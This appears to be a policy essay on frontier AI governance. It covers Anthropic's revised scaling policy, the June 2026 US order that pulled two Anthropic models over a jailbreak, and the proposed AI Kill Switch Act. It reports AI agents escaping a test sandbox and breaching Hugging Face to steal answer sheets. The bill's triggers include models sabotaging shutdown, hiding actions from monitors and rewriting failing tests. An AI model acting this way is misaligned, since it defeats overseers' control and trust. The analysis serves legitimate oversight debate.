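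On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy two weeks later.

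The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second, more demanding list in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The Greek Courier (2026) quoted the same argument from the February text.

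Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before it had lost anything by pausing. The company used its power to rewrite the policy rather than rely on the emergency exception of 2023, which required an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic kept a conditional version of the promise in an appendix, where it commits to following the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The note that Anthropic remains free to pause adds little, since any company can do so.

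### Has progress doubled?

Under the current policy, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as without significant help from AI. This second route counts only if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

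Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year's gain would be 9 times 9, or 81-fold. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating how close the company was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024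 and October 2025.

Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

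That guess affects whether the threshold has been reached, because the policy compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, and the actual rate is only 1.6 times that. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives a ratio of just over 2. Competent people can therefore still disagree about whether a company has reached a numerically exact trigger.

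In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and said it seemed "plausible" that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

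Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its securities filings show how quickly its position changed. Zinner (2026) compared three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall pace of its work, not on its existing models. The day before, it had reported in the system card (a safety report) for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of the whole company.

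Allowing a forecast to meet the threshold is sensible. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

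### What meeting the threshold required

The current policy attaches no pause to this threshold and no delay in releasing models. It attaches a programme of work. Anthropic says that it will:

- fund and complete ambitious "moonshot" research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from staff and from AI systems themselves, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
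- systematically assess its models' behaviour, partly by studying their internal workings
- make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for the same threshold are much harder to satisfy. They say a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not significantly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. The developer should show the same for malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic now offers these standards as advice, whereas under the old policy a company that couldn't provide the required protections had to stop.

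Anthropic had begun some of the work before November. It had launched the security projects by April, and METR's review of the August report provided outside scrutiny of the section on automated research. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it did not present the programme as finished. It said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy leaves much of the detail to a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

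### Does it help if one company pauses?

Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise depends on what rivals would do during a pause. This invented example has two developers, one careful and one less so. The figures are the percentage points each adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Careful company continues | Careful company pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 2 | 0 |
| Rival | 6 | 9 |
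| Total | 8 | 9 |

On these numbers, pausing makes the world slightly more dangerous, because the rival adds more risk once the careful company is no longer there to set an example, share safety research or win customers. But nobody knows whether a real pause would have this effect. If the rival's figure stayed at 6, pausing would cut the total from 8 to 6. Even if the rival's figure would otherwise rise as assumed, the expected total would fall below 8 if the pause had more than a one in nine chance of persuading the rival to stop too, which would remove its risk as well. A leading developer that made a large sacrifice by stopping might be quite persuasive to governments as well as to rivals.

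A company with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be ahead, so the argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause than a short one. Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as pausing for 90 days while outsiders examined the evidence.

Anthropic's conditional commitments avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone. But if every developer promises to hold back only when the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking a promise. To prevent this, one developer has to hold back first, or all of them have to do so together under joint limits like those OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026.

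### Broken promise or honest revision?

Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it began to look expensive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise, and calls the pause the only commitment in the policy that bound it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that by November 2026 the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company and cited the February change.

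Defenders reply that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worse than none, because it misleads the public and may distort the company's own judgment. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff to find models safe supports this. After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it announced that it had met a threshold based on a forecast, rather than waiting for clearer results. This is some evidence that the new policy makes the company more candid, though one would also expect it of a company that has little to lose from the finding.

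Anthropic changed course two weeks after it admitted that it could barely rule out that a threshold had been reached. The timing is consistent with a company avoiding an obligation, but also with one that had just realised the obligation was unworkable.

Internal forecasts would be better evidence. The 2023 policy called for a forecast before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. If Anthropic kept making them, those from late 2025 would show whether it expected to cross a threshold without the required protections. The critics would be largely right if Anthropic expected this and then removed the requirement. Otherwise, the defenders' account would be more believable.

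Outsiders can also watch how Anthropic behaves where competition gives it less of an excuse. Its record there is mixed. It gave METR unusual access, and METR published conclusions that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic's public report in August was more reassuring than the private one. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The result could have been published as a single percentage, which would hardly have helped a rival build a better model.

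If other leading developers agreed to pause and outsiders could verify it, Anthropic would lose its stated reason for continuing, which would make this the clearest test of its willingness to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for something close to this. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on September 12 he urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, while METR was at the company measuring how much that pace had increased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. If that reading is right, even a joint pause would be a major sacrifice for Anthropic, and the company could find a new reason not to join.

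### The power to rewrite

The 2023 promise did some good in the 29 months it lasted. It gave staff a deadline, and Anthropic counts the pressure it created as one of the policy's successes. The company had its level 3 protections in place in May 2025. The promise may have worked partly because staff believed the company would honour it. But the temptation to rewrite such a promise grows as the trigger gets closer, so anyone relying on it should trust it less.

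Anthropic could have made the policy harder to rewrite. Its board only had to consult the Trust, and the 2023 procedure set no waiting period between announcing a change and applying it. A rule delaying any loosening by a year, and barring it for models already in training, would have kept the promise to pause in force through November 2026. The company could also have required the Trust's consent.

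The Trust's consent would be a real check only while the Trust stayed independent. After the share sale, the Trust will elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Under California's SB 53, a developer still decides whether its framework contains a promise to pause.

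## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after the head of Amazon raised an alarm about them. No law or agreement had set out beforehand what would justify such a step. The case shows how much a government can do without a pre-agreed trigger, and what it lacks without one.

### From launch to shutdown and back

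Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

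The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If their assessment pointed to unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. The power would cover only those four dangers, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

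Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals published alongside the essay, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

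On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Jassy was worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the public model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.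 The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Detecting the problem took at most two days from launch. Establishing the facts, authorising action and carrying it out took about one more day, and reversing the decision took 18 days.

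### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the government's case publicly. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, called export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

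Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a particular behaviour. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of behaviours. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor software weaknesses, all already known, that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

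Anthropic later tested that claim. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses that Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of these weaknesses. All eight other models Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. But *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading, for much the same reason. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department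 makes such assessments and gave no details of this one. Anthropic's account is therefore better supported, though partly because only Anthropic has shown its evidence.

Although the order was reversed, officials can still say that it achieved its purpose, because while it was in force Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. However, the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

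### How export law became a shutdown power

The United States had no law for recalling an AI model the way regulators recall a drug. Christakis writes that emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and that the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export control was the strongest power officials could use immediately.

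The probable legal argument has three steps. The first is that the models are subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under a 2018 statute. The regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods, so a company can export something without physically shipping it.

The second step is the deemed-export rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer working there, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents, but it does apply to foreign employees on temporary visas.

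The third step is the "is informed" letter. A department normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, but this kind of letter lets the export-control bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

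Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, is unacceptable. The order also covered Canadians, which makes the second provision an odd basis for it.

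### Is using a model an export?

The argument is weakest on the word "release". The deemed-export rule applies only if a company releases technology to a foreign person. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights probably receives the technology, but a customer sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

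Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its sponsor offered the text again as an amendment on June 29, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls (House Rules Committee, 2026). The bill is only suggestive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to clarify a power that an agency already has.

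The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers the source code a programmer writes but not the object code a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code.

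Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might justify controlling those answers. It is harder to see how it justifies requiring a licence for every question a foreigner asks, unless the model's filters can't separate dangerous answers from the rest. Whether they could was the point in dispute.

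No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have it vacated (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. The President's emergency tariffs reached the Supreme Court, but this order's legal basis never did, so the Commerce Department can try the same theory on another developer at any time.

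### What the order lacked

An old statute already allows fast action, so advance rules would be worth having mainly if they supplied standards, even treatment, a sensible scope and some form of review.

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions and required a licence "until further notice", so Anthropic had no stated condition to meet (News Times, 2026). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that officials might have had in mind. They could ask whether a model adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, or simply whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence, that GPT-5.5 could do the same, works only under the first test. Under the second, GPT-5.5 should have faced controls too.

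The Commerce Department had the means to apply either test, since it already had a centre that tests frontier models. But in Hoefer's view, it lacked a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls was no clearer. Fortune (2026) reported that he credited two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which another developer could not test for.

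Without a standard, people looked for a motive in the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February and March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, about Anthropic. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, Fortune (2026) reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the official record behind the designation as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

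Some evidence counts against the charge of favouritism. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute (Fortune, 2026), and the June order came from a different department. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after its own. Favouritism remains unproven, but even officials who acted in good faith would struggle to rebut the charge, because they can't point to a rule that they would have applied to any other company.

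The order also restricted access by nationality, which was an odd place to draw the line. Christakis observes that it did not apply to an American cybercriminal but cut off a French specialist defending a hospital. He thinks officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used nationality because export law is built around it. The order could have slowed the repair, since it barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the models. In the meantime, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship. A law written for unsafe models could have let officials suspend only the public version, or only that version's work on security flaws, for users of every nationality.

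Kessler confirmed that other departments had not examined the order before it went out. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their approval. The government did not have to hold a hearing or set an end date.

### Would a written standard have done better?

Amodei's proposal would have covered cybersecurity, which is one of his four dangers. But Anthropic says that the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A rule based on testing before release might well have let the model through.

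Amazon's finding came after the launch. Under Amodei's proposal, officials would have needed an outside assessment before acting on it. If that had taken two weeks and the flaw was as severe as Sacks described, attackers could have used it in the meantime. Hoefer takes this danger seriously, because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A written standard might also have covered only universal jailbreaks and missed a narrow one that did real damage.

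If Anthropic was right about the facts, though, a standard that led to no shutdown would have worked correctly. After the episode, the company began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June flaw would score very low on the first measure according to Anthropic's evidence, and presumably high according to Sacks's account. With such a scale, a laboratory could have settled much of the disagreement, though not all of it, by giving other models the same task.

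A law could also let officials suspend a model at once on preliminary evidence, with the suspension lapsing unless independent testers confirmed the danger within, say, a week. Under such a law, the government could have taken the same action on June 12, but would have needed independent confirmation by June 19 to keep the models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* favours a similar temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

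### Effects on allies and defenders

The order cut off people who were using the models for protection. Allied governments had been relying on Anthropic's Mythos models to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted their cyber capabilities. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, according to the Miami Herald. The think tank CEPA reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research behind the order, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

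The critics argue that defenders need to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that can't find flaws is little help in fixing them, while attackers can turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. This is a strong argument if the flaw in Fable was narrow. If it gave attackers something new, that harm would have to be weighed against the loss to defenders, and the critics offer expert judgment on that balance rather than measurements.

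European politicians on the left and right took the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too much on American technology. Many called it a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis rejects that description, since the officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone and Americans lost access as well. But he accepts the worry that one government could remove a tool used worldwide without consulting its allies. Just Security found it ironic that the government made Anthropic cut off US allies a week after a presidential memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to cut off AI systems on which US national security depended.

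### The rules since June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then test the models and help choose trusted partners for early access. The order stated explicitly that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

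The scheme now looks less voluntary. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for official approval before launching it broadly in July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's process. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research.

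The administration reportedly completed the details of the scheme in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to licensing without a statute and invites abuse. In theory, officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

The bureau therefore has discretion over when to use this power and has not published what would trigger it. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a control listing the technical features that concern it, which would at least give every developer the same threshold. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Some members of Congress have tried to write a standard, most directly in the AI Kill Switch Act.

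## The AI Kill Switch Act: a US power triggered by incidents

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after any of four kinds of incident.

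Congress has not passed the bill, H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though probably from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the new House and have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

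A separate Senate bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, has also stalled. It would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

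### Which companies and models it covers

Lieu and Moran's bill has two financial tests that answer part of Paul's objection. The first defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The Secretary determines the price, so a company can't avoid coverage by showing that it trained the model for less on its own chips.

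Under the second test, the company must be a "covered entity", which means that it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

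In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, predicts that few companies will reach the revenue threshold. She also notes that the bill goes further than many state safety bills because it covers companies that build products on frontier models. A medical software company that earned $500 million a year from such a product could therefore qualify, but a doctor who uses the product would not.

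The computing test becomes harder to meet as computing gets cheaper. If $100 million buys 40 million hours on a leading chip this year and 80 million next year, a model that took 60 million hours to develop would be above the threshold this year but below it next year, although it would be just as dangerous.

It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally, or one in its first year of sales. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. But that condition is part of the bill's definition of a covered entity, while its definition of a covered technology requires only a certain amount of computing power. A company that qualifies because one of its models sold well last year would therefore arguably have to be able to shut down all its large models, including new and unreleased ones.

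The company's lawyers could reply that the revenue must come from "such technology", so the duty applies only to the model that earned the money. On that interpretation, Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, had no revenue in 2025 and would be exempt until January 2027. Developers now replace their main models every few months, so many models would be exempt for most of their time on the market.

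Under either interpretation, the bill doesn't apply to a new company with no customers or revenue. A start-up could spend $2 billion on computing, keep the resulting model to itself, and remain exempt even if that model were the most capable in the world.

The Secretary could fix many of these problems. The bill requires a rule updating both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and the Secretary could use it to treat all versions of a model as one technology. But this power does not cover the four incidents.

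### The four incidents

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Outside testing, these events count:

| Covered incident | Is harm necessary? | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system | No | Whether interference by a person counts, or only interference by the AI system |
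| Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Whether the system caused the harm |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | What an AI system's intention is, and when silence becomes concealment |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | How to tell a goal from a mistake |

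The threshold for deaths and damage is the most precise. It is much lower than the one in California's SB 53, which is 50 people or $1 billion. It probably also covers some deliberate misuse, since a developer does not intend a criminal customer's attack.

Causation may still be hard to establish. If an AI agent switches off a substation and ten people die in the blackout, the case is fairly simple. If a chatbot encourages suicidal users, the deaths may be spread over many months, and each may have several causes. The bill doesn't specify whether such deaths count as one incident. Estimating economic damage could take months.

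Concealment and loss of control can trigger the power much earlier, but they are vague. The bill gives four examples of loss of control:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting
- changing safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights

Engineers could often check the last of these in their access logs. But these are only examples, and the general definition sets no minimum level of seriousness. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test so that its program passes is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and so is a chatbot that flatters users to get better ratings.

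If these two triggers are interpreted broadly, every large developer would constantly have covered incidents to report. Gomez and colleagues warned about triggers like this. A narrow interpretation would let a company dismiss a serious warning as an ordinary software fault. Two people with the same logs could easily disagree about whether an incident is covered, so the triggers fail the standard that Britain's technology department proposed for capability thresholds. Requiring that the conduct create a substantial risk of serious harm would help, though people would then argue about what "substantial" means.

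### From incident to order

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is slow for an emergency, and researchers have proposed 24 hours for incidents that threaten national security. The 15 days start only when the company realises it has a covered incident, so a company that misjudges what it has seen may not report at all.

The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would then consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The response could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.

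Evidence of a credible risk does not activate this power, though some of the bill's supporters have suggested that it does. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for empowering the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

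The bill uses the words "credible risk" in the part about what companies must be able to do. When writing those rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework for responding to evidence of such a risk. A company might slow the system down, limit its users or computing power, disable one ability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could still require only the basic abilities to cut off users and shut the system down, although Lieu's office describes the bill as establishing the framework.

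The requirement that an incident has occurred matters much more for dangerous knowledge than for loss of control. Three of the four incidents can happen without anyone being hurt, so if a deployed model hides its actions from a monitor, the Secretary can act before it does any damage. But suppose a controlled study shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Holden Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment would stop the developer from deploying that model without strong protections. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could not issue an order, because no incident would have occurred yet.

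Lieu's office cites the June order as one of two recent incidents that the bill addresses, but the order would have faced the same problem. Even if David Sacks was right that Fable had a dangerous jailbreak, the finding came from researchers who showed what an attacker could do. The Secretary would probably have had to wait for a real attack or stretch the definition of loss of control to cover a model that does what a malicious user asks.

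Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary "may" act but does not have to. This discretion is probably necessary because the triggers are so broad. An automatic shutdown whenever a model pursued an unintended goal would soon close down much of the industry. But Congress could make the response automatic for the clearest events, for example by requiring a 48-hour suspension of any model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

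Discretion also means that the government has not committed to using the power. A Secretary who shuts down a widely used model will get complaints from its customers within minutes, and may never prove that the shutdown prevented anything. When the evidence is unclear, waiting for more will usually look safer for the Secretary's career.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

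Within 48 hours of the order, the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days from the request to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, since any company could otherwise delay complying by appealing. But the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, the order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress. Still, a company would know which finding it had to contest, which Anthropic did not know in June.

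### A breach that began inside a test

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for the test. They first escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was running them.

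OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21 and later published a technical account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents also reached other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

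The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that within a few weeks that summer, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

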